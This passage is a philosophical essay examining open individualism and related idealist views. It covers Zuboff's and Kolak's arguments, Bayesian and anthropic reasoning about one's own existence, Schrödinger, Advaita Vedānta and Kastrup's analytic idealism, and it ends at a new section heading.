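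The comparison shows that some things have this kind of identity, but we still need a reason to think that experiences do. A performance is also an instance of a repeatable pattern, yet two performances of one symphony are two events. If experiences are like performances, two exactly similar brains have two experiences. Zuboff's view also seems to imply that a thousand brains in exactly the same pain would have only one pain between them. This is hard to believe if we think the scientist would make things worse by adding more brains.

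He prefers the novel because of the brain exchange, so the comparison explains his conclusion more than it supports it. Closer To Truth also connects it with his functionalism, the view that a mind depends on a pattern of activity and not on the material that carries it. An idealist need not be a functionalist, and one who isn't could deny that two similar brains must come with similar experiences.

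### One listener, two evenings

So far the two brains have had exactly the same experience. If sharing a subject required this, Anna and Ben would not share one, since their lives are different. Zuboff therefore has the scientist give one brain the feeling of a jab in the back and the other the sound of a familiar voice. There was one subject until that moment, and now there are two experiences that exclude each other.

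Zuboff compares this with the divided-brain patients. He adapts an example of Parfit's in which you can press a button that temporarily stops the two halves of your brain from communicating. Tonight the radio is broadcasting a concert you have long wanted to hear, but you also have dull material to study. You send the music to the right half and the study material to the left, and press the button. Zuboff asks whether you will enjoy your evening.

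Zuboff concludes that you will experience both the concert and the boredom of studying, in separate streams. Nothing favours one half of your brain over the other, so you have no more reason to expect only the concert than only the studying. Nor could you experience neither. If a stroke had disabled the left half, you would have heard the concert, and if it had disabled the right half, you would have studied. It would be odd if having both halves working were worse for you than losing one. In one stream you will hear music and seem to be doing nothing else, and in the other you will study and wonder what happened to the concert.

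Each stream seems complete because nothing in it represents what it leaves out. To notice that something was missing from the music, you would need some awareness of the studying alongside it, and the button has removed that awareness. So we should expect an experience to seem complete whether or not its subject is having another one elsewhere.

Someone could say instead that the button creates a second subject. Zuboff replies that we must then say what happened to you. You cannot be both of the resulting subjects if they are distinct, there is no reason to pick one over the other, and you have not stopped existing, because either half of your brain alone could have kept you going. This reply is strongest against closed individualists. Parfit would say that neither subject is strictly you but that each gives you what you wanted from survival.

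Even if Zuboff is right about the concert, the two streams are connected in ways that Anna's and Ben's are not. They belong to one organism, come from a single earlier stream, and will rejoin when the anaesthetic wears off. A closed individualist could accept that one subject sometimes has two streams but insist that both must be in the same body. The case removes one obstacle to open individualism by undermining the assumption that separate streams must have separate subjects. To extend the conclusion to Anna and Ben, Zuboff also needs to show that two streams can have the same subject without sharing a body or a past.

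### What makes an experience mine?

Zuboff argues that integration, the joining of experiences, only reveals that an experience is mine and does not make it mine. His example is the fifth bite of a breakfast he ate 38 days earlier. He can no longer recall it, and it has almost no connection with his present experience, but it was his. He also describes patients whose brain damage cuts off the visual areas from the speech centre. They report that they are blind but use their eyes to move around and handle objects, and few people would say that such a patient is two subjects.

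Zuboff then asks which features of your present experience you could change and still have it be yours. The colours in front of you could be different. You could be having a wild dream. You could have eaten other food for the past few years, so that your body contained none of its present atoms. The experience would still be yours in each case, and Zuboff thinks immediacy is the only feature it could not lose. All experiences have immediacy, because an experience that was not present to anyone would not be an experience.

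He extends this into what he calls the continuum argument. If Anna had differed by one atom, one memory or one gene in one cell, she would still have existed and been fully present. The same applies to each further small difference. Small enough steps lead from Anna to Ben, or to a bat, and she is fully present at every one.

This looks like the ancient fallacy which "proves" that a bald man has a full head of hair because one hair never makes the difference. Zuboff denies making this mistake, because baldness depends on hairs, whereas he thinks identity doesn't depend on atoms or memories at all. He compares his argument with Newton's cannon. If a cannon on a mountain fires balls faster and faster, eventually one will orbit the Earth as the Moon does. The extra speed never turns earthly matter into heavenly matter, because speed is irrelevant to what kind of matter the ball is.

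But Zuboff cannot defend the argument against the charge of fallacy by assuming that atoms and memories are irrelevant, because we learn that only if the argument works. He needs the premise he used in the brain exchange, that a subject is either wholly present or wholly absent. Given that premise, a closed individualist who ties Anna to her atoms or memories has to accept that at some point one more atom would replace her with somebody else. That is hard to believe but not contradictory, and some people may find it easier to believe than the claim that Anna is a bat. Zuboff's separate argument from the improbability of one's own existence does not rely on these borderline cases.

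### Dissolving the borders

Kolak mostly defends open individualism against objections. In *Identity borders* (2004), a chapter of his book, he lists eight borders that seem to rule the view out and says he has shown that none of them is necessarily a boundary. They include our bodies, our locations, our psychologies, the unity of each person's consciousness, causal history and souls.

In *Physiological borders* (2004), he also points out that we draw a border between self and other in dreams, just as we do in waking experience. While Anna is dreaming, she treats the people she talks to as other people, but when she wakes up she does not think she was in anyone else's company. Someone can therefore seem to be another person without being one. A solipsist could use the same example, so it does not favour open individualism over solipsism.

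On the bodily border, Kolak's chapter *Spatial borders* (2004) relies on John Locke's story of a prince whose memories turn up in a cobbler's body. Locke thought the result would be the same person as the prince but a different human being. Kolak takes from the story only that counting human bodies is not the same as counting persons, and he does not need Locke's view that memory makes the person.

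Kolak is most interested in the psychological border, because it is the one that Parfit, Robert Nozick and Sydney Shoemaker keep. He explains in *Psychological borders* (2004) that they are willing to loosen the other boundaries between people but think the most reasonable place to draw the remaining one is along differences of memory and character. Edralis describes how Kolak tests this view with an imaginary virus, Memoraids, which gradually wipes out all your memories and then gives you new ones and a new personality. You will be in terrible pain while you have no memories and again after the new ones are in place.

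If memory and character made you who you are, the virus would kill you and the pain would be someone else's. You might pity the victim, but you would have no reason to dread the pain. Yet Kolak says that "if I had Memoraids I would be afraid of pain, not death", so he thinks he would survive without any psychological connection to his earlier self. If one person can have entirely different memories and character at different times, then the differences between Anna's and Ben's memories and characters do not make them two people.

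Many readers will share Kolak's fear, but they may have it because the patient keeps the same body and brain throughout. In the story of the prince and the cobbler, the body changes but the memories stay. Anna and Ben share neither a body nor memories. A chess club can survive a complete change of members or a switch from chess to bridge, but if both happened on the same day, we would probably call it a new club. Similarly, the borders of body and memory might together make a boundary between persons, even if neither does so alone.

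Kolak says that the borders fail collectively as well as individually. He can support this by combining the changes gradually, as Zuboff does in the continuum argument, but he then needs Zuboff's premise that survival is all-or-nothing. He also uses cases of fission, in which one person divides into two. Parfit accepts that each of the resulting people gives you everything that matters in survival. But you cannot be identical to two people, so he concludes that identity is not what matters. Kolak shares Parfit's intuition about fission but keeps the view that identity is what matters, so he concludes that fission preserves identity and that one person can be in two places. In *Room for a view* (2008), he writes that almost every philosopher on the subject has wrongly assumed that fission destroys identity.

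Both arguments are valid, and the choice between them depends on which is harder to believe, that identity does not matter or that the two people are one. Edralis, who is sympathetic to Kolak, suspects that the disagreement is partly verbal, because Parfit uses "person" to mean a human being with a certain psychology, while Kolak uses it to mean the subject who has the experiences.

Kolak considers causal history in *Causal borders* (2004). Perhaps Anna's changes are all hers because each of her states causes the next, and no such chain connects her with Ben. Fission shows that such a chain can branch, but both branches lead back to Anna and neither to Ben. To remove this border, an open individualist has to persuade us that someone could survive a break in the chain, as Anna does in Zuboff's story of the meteorite.

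Souls are a more serious difficulty for an idealist. In *Metaphysical borders* (2004), Kolak considers the objection that a teletransporter, an imaginary machine that makes a perfect copy of you elsewhere, might fail to copy your immaterial soul. An open individualist can answer that if a new soul took over Anna's life each night and inherited her memories, she would never find out. But this shows only that souls would be hard to track. Berkeley, who thinks each spirit is a distinct substance, can say that Anna and Ben differ simply because they are two spirits.

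Kolak concludes only that the eight borders do not rule out open individualism, so he has to argue separately that it is the best account of who we are. Catterson (2008), in *Changing the subject*, objects that even if we have no necessary and sufficient conditions for telling one person from another, it does not follow that there is only one person. Catterson defends the "simple view", on which we can know that we continue as subjects without being able to analyse what this consists in. If so, the difference between two subjects may also have no analysis.

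### One quality or one owner?

Zuboff is not content with possibility. He argues that all experience is mine because all experience has the immediacy that makes it mine. The obvious reply is that experiences could be alike in this respect and still have different owners. Every marriage involves a spouse, but we are not all married to the same person. If H(*s*, *e*) means that subject *s* has experience *e*, then

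∀*e* ∃*s* H(*s*, *e*) does not imply ∃*s* ∀*e* H(*s*, *e*).

Every experience is present to someone, but there may be no one to whom every experience is present.

Zuboff's own comparison with colour shows the problem. He imagines people who have seen only one red object and who think that being red requires its shape and size. They are wrong, and Zuboff believes Anna is likewise wrong to think that being "mine" requires her body. But if they find another red object, there will be one colour and two red things. If the subject is like the colour, it is a quality that experiences share, and it is odd to say that a quality feels pain. If it is like the red things, there can be many subjects. Zuboff denies that you are the abstract quality, and says instead that any being with immediate experience "has everything it takes to be you".

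Zuboff defends this view by asking what else could make an experience mine. He starts from Thomas Nagel, who imagined a complete description of the world that included everyone's thoughts and feelings but did not use the word "I" from any particular point of view. The description seems to leave out the fact of which person is me. Zuboff thinks there is no such fact. The description already includes Anna's thought "I am the subject of these experiences" and Ben's identical thought. It gives neither of them a special status, so if the description is complete, neither of them has one.

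We can accept all this and still believe in two subjects. The word "here" works the same way. Every place is "here" to whoever is in it, and no place is the real "here", but the kitchen and the garden are still two places. Zuboff himself compares "I" with "here" and "now", and grants that different times are distinct. So the comparison suggests that Anna and Ben are each "me" from their own point of view but are still distinct from each other.

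Zuboff answers that they are distinct as organisms but that nothing further makes them distinct as experiencers. This assumes that two subjects would have to differ in some further way, which Max Black's example of the two spheres gives reason to doubt. The objection therefore succeeds against the argument from immediacy on its own. Zuboff needs the brain exchange and the continuum to show that bare differences between subjects cause problems. Those arguments depend on a premise that empty individualists deny and on a link between subjects and matter that Berkeley denies.

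### In pain and not in pain

The other objection would refute open individualism if it worked. Identical things have all the same properties, but when Ben stubs his toe, he is in pain and Anna is not, so they cannot be identical.

An open individualist can reply that we already accept that one person can be in pain at one time and not at another. Anna had a headache yesterday and has none today, and nobody infers that there are two Annas. In the same way, one subject could be in pain in Ben's stream and not in Anna's. Edralis reports Kolak's view that being several selves at once is no more mysterious than being several selves one after another. Kolak says that even the ordinary view identifies "the living with the dead" when it treats a past self and a present one as the same person.

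The comparison with time is imperfect, because Anna doesn't feel yesterday's headache now that it is over, whereas Ben's toe hurts now. A pain I don't feel doesn't seem to be mine, and Zuboff insists that a real pain has to hurt. He must therefore say that Ben's pain does hurt the subject who is Anna, in Ben's stream of experience, even while she sincerely says "I feel fine".

The divided brain makes this easier to understand. If the patient who denied seeing the word "spoon" but picked out a spoon by touch was one subject, he did see the word, and his denial was true only of the stream from which he spoke. Anna's "I feel fine" would likewise be true only of the stream from which she speaks. She cannot rule out having other streams by introspection, because it gives her access only to this one.

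This reply removes the contradiction, but a closed individualist can describe the same facts by saying there are two subjects, one in pain and one not. Both descriptions predict that Ben will wince, Anna will feel nothing in her foot, and each will take their own experience to be all there is.

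## Can probability tell us how many minds there are?

Watching Anna and Ben cannot settle whether they are one subject or two, but Zuboff thinks Anna has better evidence in her own existence. He argues that her existence was extremely improbable if she is a separate subject, but unsurprising if every conscious being is her. Similar reasoning bears on solipsism, because Anna's chance of existing may depend on how many minds there are.

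### A thousand coins

We can use Bayes's rule to compare two hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, in the light of some evidence E. In its odds form the rule is:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

The left side gives the odds of H₁ against H₂ after we take the evidence into account. The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, or the odds before we consider the evidence. The second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable the evidence is if H₁ is true than if H₂ is true.

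Zuboff imagines that you walk into a room and find a thousand coins on the floor, all heads up. You may not examine them. One person tells you that your host dropped a box of double-headed coins, and another tells you that the coins were fair. Double-headed coins were certain to land this way, while fair coins had a chance of 1 in 2<sup>1000</sup>, or about 1 in 10<sup>301</sup>. If you trusted both people equally, the odds are now 2<sup>1000</sup> to 1 that the coins were double-headed. Even if you had thought double-headed coins a billion billion times less likely than fair ones, the odds in their favour would still be about 10<sup>283</sup> to 1.

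### The sperm lottery

Zuboff estimates, conservatively, that 200 million sperm cells compete in each human conception. On the ordinary view, if a different one had reached the egg, Anna's parents would have had a different child and she would never have existed. Her parents also had to be conceived, each against the same odds. The chance that all three conceptions involved the right sperm cell is 1 in (2 × 10<sup>8</sup>)<sup>3</sup>, or 1 in 8 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Each earlier conception in her ancestry, which goes back to before the dinosaurs, lowers the chance further.

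On open individualism, which Zuboff calls universalism, it makes no difference which sperm won. Any conscious being would have been Anna's subject, so if there was going to be conscious life, the probability that she would exist was 1. Starting from even odds, three conceptions favour universalism by 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 1. Zuboff gives a short version of the argument in *Finding Myself* (2025), which the LessWrong post *a brief proof that you are every conscious thing* reproduces. In it, he points out that thirty-seven conceptions are enough to match the improbability of the thousand coins.

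He supports the argument with a story about a hotel with countless rooms, each holding a drugged sleeper. The organizers wake one sleeper chosen at random in the hard game and everyone in the easy game. If you thought the two games equally likely beforehand and then woke up, you should conclude that they almost certainly played the easy one. With a million rooms, the odds would be a million to one. Zuboff thinks being born is like waking in the hard game if the ordinary view of persons is true, and like waking in the easy game if universalism is true.

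A hotel visitor's inference from seeing a player awake depends on how the visitor came to see that player. In Zuboff's 1990 paper, a visitor who picks a name at random from the full list of guests, and finds that person awake, can also infer the easy game. But if the organizers would have shown the visitor someone awake whichever game they played, the visitor learns nothing about which game it was. The visitor may then overhear the player infer the easy game, and agree that this is good reasoning for the player, but still be unable to share the conclusion. In *The Perspectival Nature of Probability and Inference*, Zuboff argues more generally that two observers with the same information may rightly disagree about how probable an event is. This is why he tells Anna to start from her own existence instead of Ben's, since she was only ever going to meet people who had been born.

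### Is it a coincidence that I was born?

One commenter on the LessWrong post objects that by this reasoning every card game must be rigged, since any particular order of the cards is extremely improbable. Zuboff had already answered this objection in 1990, arguing that an improbable result is a coincidence only if something picked it out independently. Suppose one person bets on a single number at a roulette wheel with 37 numbers. If the ball lands on that number, this is a coincidence, because the bet and the ball picked it out separately. If nobody has bet, whatever number comes up needs no explanation. If people have bet on most of the numbers, an onlooker shouldn't be surprised that somebody won, but the winner can be surprised that she did, because she was tied to her own bet whether it won or lost.

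Zuboff thinks Anna is like the winner, since she had to be herself "win or lose". But the winner was at the table before the wheel turned, and the sleepers were in their beds before the game began. No one was in that position before Anna was conceived. If nothing singled her out until she existed, her saying "me" afterwards is more like pointing at whichever number came up than like winning.

A defender can reply that the ordinary view singles Anna out by requiring one particular sperm for her existence. That requirement may be correct, but it does not follow that there was a possible Anna who could win or lose the lottery. If a different acorn had sprouted, the oak in the field would not have existed, and nobody concludes from this that all oaks are one oak. Zuboff would say that an oak has no point of view from which its existence could be lucky. Anna does have a point of view, but she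 has it only because she was born.

Another objection is that a selection effect explains Anna's evidence. She could never have observed her own non-existence, because only people who exist can ask why they do. Robert Lawrence Kuhn, who runs Closer To Truth, endorses this objection, though he admits that he is not comfortable doing so. Zuboff replied that the woken player in the hotel could not have observed staying asleep either, and that the player's inference still holds. He added that the selection effect guarantees only that whoever asks exists, and leaves it just as unlikely that the person is you.

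Zuboff is right that evidence can count even when we could not have observed the alternative. Another LessWrong commenter points out that Anna's birth has already happened, but this does not matter, because the coins in the hotel example had already fallen too. But the example does not resolve the difficulty about who was there beforehand. The case for universalism therefore depends on what Anna takes her evidence to be.

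| Evidence | Probability on the ordinary view | Probability on open individualism |
|---|---|---|
| Someone exists | High | Equally high |
| The human being Anna exists | Tiny | Equally tiny |
| I exist | Tiny, according to Zuboff | 1, if anyone is conscious |

Both views can accept the same biology, so the first two statements favour neither. A LessWrong commenter makes this point about an imaginary man called Joe, whose conception was exactly as likely whether or not he shares a subject with everyone else. The original poster replies that this calculation takes Joe's existence for granted, when his existence is the evidence.

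That answer doesn't go far enough, because the two probabilities are still equal if we leave Joe's existence open. They can differ only if "I exist" means something other than "Anna exists", and on the ordinary view it doesn't, if "I" is only Anna's way of referring to herself. Zuboff needs her to think of herself as one of a vast number of possible subjects, nearly all of whom never came to exist. A closed individualist who believes in such a pool, perhaps because they think souls wait for bodies, should find the argument troubling, but one who thinks that subjects begin with their bodies can reject the assumption that there is a pool.

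### What else would make my existence easy?

Even if "I exist" is the right evidence, it supports every view on which Anna was likely to exist. The first of the two stages of Zuboff's argument supports a weaker claim than universalism. In one of his examples, your mother wakes you to fetch *Huckleberry Finn* because one of your aunts has phoned the bookshop and learned that it is in stock. Bella would have asked whether the shop had the novel anywhere, while shy Tilly would have asked only whether the book nearest the phone was that novel. Since you are awake, the caller was probably Bella. By analogy, your existence probably didn't depend on particular pieces of matter. But someone could accept this and still think it depended on a particular pattern of genes or memories.

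To rule out such patterns, Zuboff argues that most possible ones never occur in nature. If Anna could have existed only with memories of riding winged horses, she would not be here. It would be remarkable luck if the pattern she required were one that does occur. He compares this to a working password, which is more likely to have come from the doorkeeper than from a monkey typing at random. This second stage again assumes that Anna had a required pattern before anything matched it.

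Some idealists who believe in many subjects can also avoid the sperm lottery. Berkeley could say that God would have given Anna's spirit to whichever child her parents had, or to a child of other parents. Zuboff can then ask why God created her spirit rather than one of the countless other possible spirits, which moves the improbability from her conception to God's choice. This question is harder to press against McTaggart, whose selves are timeless and don't depend on conception to exist. If his view, like universalism, makes Anna's existence certain, the likelihood ratio between the two views is 1, so her existence doesn't change their relative probability.

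The argument could overcome almost any prior in favour of the ordinary view. Suppose Anna begins by thinking universalism a trillion times less likely than the ordinary view. Once she takes three conceptions into account, the odds are still 8 trillion to 1 in favour of universalism. Her full ancestry would fail to outweigh her prior only if she gave universalism a prior probability of zero, or extremely close to it. Someone might do so if they think it contradictory for one subject to be both in pain and not in pain.

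But these figures hold only if Anna should reason this way. Suppose she is only 10% confident that she should, and would otherwise give universalism a probability of one in a thousand. Her overall probability for universalism should then be roughly 10%, however many ancestors she adds, because the added ancestors matter only if the method is right.

Zuboff reached the argument by thinking about physics. Life seems possible only because quantities such as the strengths of the basic forces have suitable values. In 1968 he thought a great many universes with different laws would explain this, since some of them would suit life and only those would have observers. The logician Robert Stalnaker heard him defend this idea in 1974 and objected that if I survive a long game of Russian roulette, I can't infer that many other people were playing. Their games make it more likely that somebody survives,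 but they don't change my own chance of surviving.

Zuboff came to agree in 1981. He concluded that other universes help explain why I find myself in one that suits life, but only if I would have been present in any universe with observers. He therefore argues for many universes and universalism together. Stalnaker's point shows that "someone survived" and "I survived" can call for different explanations, but the player of Russian roulette, like the sleeper in the hotel, already existed when the game started.

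### Two rules for counting observers

Philosophers have studied a simpler case in which someone has to decide whether her own waking is evidence. Elga (2000) describes an experiment in which researchers put a woman, Sleeping Beauty, to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and after each waking they give her a drug that makes her forget it. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

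Halfers answer 1/2. They argue that Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake up, so waking tells her nothing new about the coin. Thirders answer 1/3 because there are three possible wakings, one after heads and two after tails, and she cannot tell which one this is. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Sleeping Beauty Problem* (2019) explains one argument for 1/3, in which Beauty learns "I'm awake now", a fact about her own place in the world that is more likely if the coin landed tails.

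The two answers correspond to two general rules. Under the self-sampling assumption, as *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) defines it, an observer gives each possible world its ordinary probability. She then treats herself as randomly chosen from the observers who actually exist in that world and belong to some "reference class" of observers who count. Under the self-indication assumption, she also multiplies each world's probability by the number of observers in it. If each of Beauty's wakings counts as an observer, the first rule gives 1/2 and the second gives 1/3.

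### Solipsism against eight billion minds

Suppose Anna thinks it just as likely that hers is the only mind as that there are eight billion. Suppose too that both hypotheses predict her experience equally well, which sets aside whether other minds would explain it better. If her only evidence is "I exist", self-indication favours many minds by 8 billion to 1, while self-sampling leaves the odds even.

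She also knows that her experiences are Anna's, and this can change the result. If solipsism means that only Anna's mind exists, it makes this evidence certain. In the larger world, a randomly chosen observer has one chance in 8 billion of being Anna. Self-sampling then favours solipsism by 8 billion to 1. *The Noonday Argument* (2021) finds that this result holds for an unusually wide range of reference classes, from all possible observers down to the humans alive at this moment. It even holds when the reference class is the moments of one person's life, which would lead Anna to solipsism of the present moment. We could block the result by including in the reference class the people a solipsist merely perceives, but the paper calls that almost as bizarre as solipsism.

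The paper's better solution is to divide solipsism into more specific hypotheses. If there is just one mind, it might have been Ben's, or a stranger's. Solipsism's probability of ½ is therefore split evenly among eight billion candidates, so the hypothesis that Anna's is the only mind starts with ½ × 1/(8 billion). The many-minds hypothesis starts with ½ and gives her a 1/(8 billion) chance of being Anna. Multiplying these also gives ½ × 1/(8 billion), so the odds are even again.

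| What Anna considers | Self-indication | Self-sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Only that she exists | 8 billion to 1 for many minds | Even |
| That she is Anna, if the only mind had to be Anna's | Even | 8 billion to 1 for solipsism |
| That she is Anna, if the only mind could have been anyone's | 8 billion to 1 for many minds | Even |

A solipsist may object that she means *her* mind is the only one, not just that some mind or other is. But her being the only mind gives no reason to expect that mind to have Anna's experiences instead of Ben's, so she still has to divide her prior among the possibilities. The last row of the table is the fairest comparison. There, probability gives Anna no reason to be a solipsist, and gives her a reason to reject solipsism only if she accepts self-indication.

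The standard objection to self-indication is that it favours worlds with many observers too strongly. Suppose physicists have narrowed their theories down to two, and one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. Before they run the experiment that would decide between them, a philosopher announces that the theory with more observers is a trillion times more likely. Some philosophers accept this conclusion, but most people find it presumptuous. Anna would face the same problem, because the rule that led her to favour eight billion minds over one also favours even larger numbers. If the minds that micro-idealists attribute to particles count as observers, self-indication would strongly favour micro-idealism over a world in which only people and animals have minds.

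Self-sampling has its own strange consequence, the Doomsday Argument. Suppose about 100 billion people have lived so far, and the eventual total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. A randomly chosen person is a thousand times more likely to have Anna's exact place in the birth order if the total is 200 billion. So Anna could become confident that humanity will end fairly soon without looking at any of the dangers it faces. Self-indication cancels this shift by giving the larger total a thousand times more weight. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* critically examines the arguments for adopting self-indication to avoid the Doomsday Argument. The paper also notes that the question of what counts as an observer has troubled the whole field.

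### One subject with many streams

Open individualism changes these calculations because it holds that there is only one subject, however many streams of experience there are. If Ben and everyone else are conscious, there are eight billion streams but one subject. So before Anna can weight a world by its number of observers, she has to decide whether to count subjects or streams.

Neither counting streams nor counting subjects gives Zuboff's result. If she counts streams, self-indication gives open individualism and the ordinary view equal weight, and favours each of them over solipsism by 8 billion to 1. If she counts subjects, it favours the ordinary view over open individualism by 8 billion to 1, and gives open individualism and solipsism equal weight.

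Zuboff gets this result because he considers what share of the possible subjects exist, whereas self-indication is about how many exist. Suppose the ordinary view allows M possible subjects, of whom N exist. If Anna could have been any of the M, her chance of existing was N/M, which is tiny because M is so large. Universalism allows only one possible subject, who exists if anyone does, so the chance is 1. Comparing shares gives the same answer as comparing numbers when two worlds have the same M. But M changes when Anna compares theories of what a subject is, and the two methods can then favor opposite theories. So someone who accepts self-indication doesn't have to accept Zuboff's argument.

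His argument also gives us no reason to think that Ben is conscious. A solipsist could agree that she would have been whichever mind existed, but think that only one stream of experience exists. Her existence was then as certain on her theory as it is on universalism. Zuboff says something similar about the hotel. Once we adopt universalism, he writes, we can no longer infer the easy game from waking, because the one subject would have been awake in either game. He thinks his argument for universalism survives because it targets the ordinary view, on which waking is a matter of luck. But a universalist can't then use her own existence as evidence that there are many streams, so she needs some other reason to believe that Ben's stream exists.

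Zuboff nevertheless thinks that anyone who wakes in the hotel should act as though the organizers had played the easy game. The one subject would be right in countless rooms if they had, and wrong in only one if they had not.

Elga reports that Stalnaker, who named the Sleeping Beauty problem, first learned of such examples from unpublished work by Zuboff. Zuboff later wrote about Beauty himself, first in *Time, Self and Sleeping Beauty* (2009), which was his doctoral thesis, and again in *Finding Myself*. His 1990 paper doesn't mention Beauty, but it contains a parallel argument about time. Zuboff argues that if an experience could be happening now only because a moving present had reached it, it would be an incredible coincidence that this one is happening now. He concludes that every experience is equally now, just as every experience is equally mine.

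In Beauty's case, this suggests that "I'm awake now" is no evidence for tails, because it would be true of some waking however the coin landed. She would then give heads a probability of 1/2, as halfers do. But if someone offers her a one-pound bet on tails at even odds each time she wakes, she should take it, because she will win twice if the coin landed tails and lose only once if it landed heads.

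## If there is only one mind, why do there seem to be many?

Anyone who believes in a single mind has to explain why Anna doesn't feel the pain in Ben's toe. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger, in the volume containing *What is Life?* and *Mind and Matter*, started from the opposite puzzle. He found it strange that there seem to be many conscious selves but only one world, and called this the "arithmetical paradox". In his account, each of us has private experiences, and we construct what we call the real world from the region where everyone's experiences overlap.

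### Schrödinger's two ways out

Schrödinger saw only two solutions to the paradox. The first is that each mind has its own world, as Leibniz held of his monads, with a pre-established harmony making the worlds agree. Schrödinger called this doctrine "fearful" and doubted that it relieved the paradox at all. The second is that there is one world and only one mind. He found this view in the ancient Indian Upanishads and among mystics elsewhere, such as Aziz Nasafi, a thirteenth-century Persian who compared spirit to a single light that shines through each creature as through a window.

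Schrödinger chooses one mind mainly because nobody has ever experienced consciousness in the plural. He considers situations in which we might expect to. When Anna dreams, she in some sense controls a whole cast of characters, but she is only one of them and has to wait for the others to reply. She also doesn't feel like a community, even though her body is made up of many living cells.

He takes his most detailed example from the physiologist Charles Sherrington. Suppose a lamp has to flash 60 times a second before Anna sees a steady light. When 30 flashes a second to her left eye alternate with 30 to her right, she sees flickering, which stops only when each eye gets 60. If both eyes sent their signals to the same place in her brain, the alternating flashes would look just as steady as 60 flashes from one lamp. Anna is aware of only one observer, but Sherrington wrote that it is as though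 two observers each saw one eye's image and their minds then combined.

Schrödinger's observation doesn't show that there is only one mind. If there were eight billion subjects, each would still find only one consciousness, their own. Even if there were two observers behind Anna's eyes, neither would experience being two. We should expect the same observation whether there is one subject or many.

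A single subject would not be enough to explain why there is one world, either. All of Anna's dreams are hers, but Monday's dream and Tuesday's don't take place in the same world. If one subject had both Anna's experiences and Ben's, we would still need to explain why the oak has lost a branch in both. A mind that included Anna and Ben, and imagined a single oak for both to see, would explain this better.

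It matters whether someone claims that one mind contains many subjects or that there is only one subject. If a cosmic mind is a subject and contains Anna and Ben as distinct subjects, there are at least three subjects, whereas open individualists believe there is only one.

Schrödinger seems to believe that there is only one subject. He calls a sub-mind "an atrocious monstrosity" and says the total number of minds is one. In a passage from *My View of the World* that The Marginalian (2026) reproduces, he asks why you are not your brother, and what justifies insisting on the difference. He concludes that your life is in a certain sense the whole of existence and not merely a piece of it, which would be an odd description of one part of a larger mind. He admits he is "talking religion, not science", and he doesn't claim to have solved the paradox.

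### One soul or many in Advaita Vedānta

Advaita Vedānta is the Hindu philosophy that develops this reading of the Upanishads most fully. Its followers hold that only Brahman, a single consciousness without parts, ultimately exists, and that Brahman is everyone's true self. Ignorance makes this consciousness appear as an individual soul, or *jīva*, with a body and a past. They traditionally compare the soul to the space inside a clay pot, which seems separate from the space in the next pot. Breaking both pots doesn't merge two spaces, because there was only ever one.

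Advaitins disagree about how many souls ignorance produces. Vācaspati Miśra, who wrote in the ninth or tenth century, held that each soul has its own ignorance, so there are many souls, and one can reach liberation while the rest remain bound. Other Advaitins believed in one ignorance and therefore one soul. In the sixteenth century Prakāśānanda combined this with the doctrine that things exist only while someone perceives them. Appaya Dīkṣita, who surveyed the school's disputes in the same century, recorded several versions of the one-soul view. In one, the soul animates a single body, and other people's bodies have no soul, like bodies in a dream. In another, the same soul animates every body.

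The dream version comes very close to solipsism. Critics also thought it conflicted with scripture, which names sages who have already been liberated. If there were only one soul and it had been liberated, ignorance would have ended and nobody would remain to debate the doctrine. Defenders replied that a sage's liberation is like that of a character in a dream. They could also compare the teacher of the doctrine to a dream character, since a dreamed event can wake a real sleeper.

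Defenders of the one-soul view say it differs from solipsism over who the dreamer is. A solipsist called Anna thinks she is real and Ben is a figure in her experience. According to the one-soul Advaitin, Anna's body, name and character belong to the dream as much as Ben's do, so she has no special claim to be the dreamer. On this view, even the single soul is a product of ignorance, and only Brahman is ultimately real.

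Unlike solipsism, this answer doesn't privilege one person, but it keeps the claim that there is only one stream of experience. So in the dream version, nobody feels the pain when Ben stubs his toe. If instead one soul animates every body, that soul feels Ben's pain and also sees the oak through Anna's eyes.

The version with one soul in every body is therefore close to open individualism. But Advaitins usually describe the true self as a witness that never suffers, and assign pain to the mind that the witness illuminates, whereas Zuboff says that Ben's pain really hurts the one subject. The Advaitin who believes in many souls is harder to classify, because there is one subject if "subject" means the witness, but many if it means the soul that suffers and seeks liberation.

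### Kastrup's dissociated universe

Advaitins attribute the appearance of many minds to ignorance. In *The Universe in Consciousness*, the idealist Bernardo Kastrup (2018) attributes it to dissociation, a process that psychiatrists have observed in patients. His position, which he calls analytic idealism, is that there is only cosmic consciousness, that each living organism is a dissociated part of it, and that the inanimate world is how its thoughts look to these parts.

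Dissociation is a breakdown in the normal connections between a person's experiences. Kastrup pictures a healthy mind as a network of thoughts, feelings and memories linked by association, as when a smell brings back a memory that leads to a thought. A chain of links leads from any point in the network to any other. In dissociation, a cluster of points loses its links to the rest, so nothing inside it can call up anything outside it. In dissociative identity disorder, formerly called multiple personality disorder, such clusters form distinct personalities, or "alters". Kastrup thinks that Anna and Ben are alters of the universe, and that this is why she cannot read his mind.

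Thoughts on one side of a dissociative boundary can still affect what happens on the other, just as unconscious feelings can affect people's behaviour. When the thoughts of cosmic consciousness act on Anna's boundary, she has perceptions. These need not resemble the thoughts that cause them, any more than a computer icon needs to resemble the file it stands for. Because the same thoughts surround Anna and Ben, they both see that the oak has lost a branch. This account of their shared world is simpler than Leibniz's, and it depends on one mind containing them both.

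Kastrup draws the boundaries around living things, including plants and amoebae, because their metabolism marks them off from their surroundings. He excludes robots and language programs, which he says merely simulate the behaviour of living beings. But the cells in Anna's body metabolize too, so if an amoeba is an alter, we need a reason to deny that one of her white blood cells is. Kastrup says her experience is unified and gives her no reason to think it is made up of smaller subjects, but she would have the same unified experience if her cells had separate experiences of their own.

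It is not entirely clear how many subjects Kastrup believes in. He writes that "different alters are different subjects", and that when alters form, an original subject breaks up into several. That makes Anna and Ben two subjects in one mind. But he also says that the basic sense of being an "I" is the same in every alter, because it belongs to cosmic consciousness, and that the separation between alters is an illusion. Those statements sound more like open individualism.

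### A patient who was blind in some personalities

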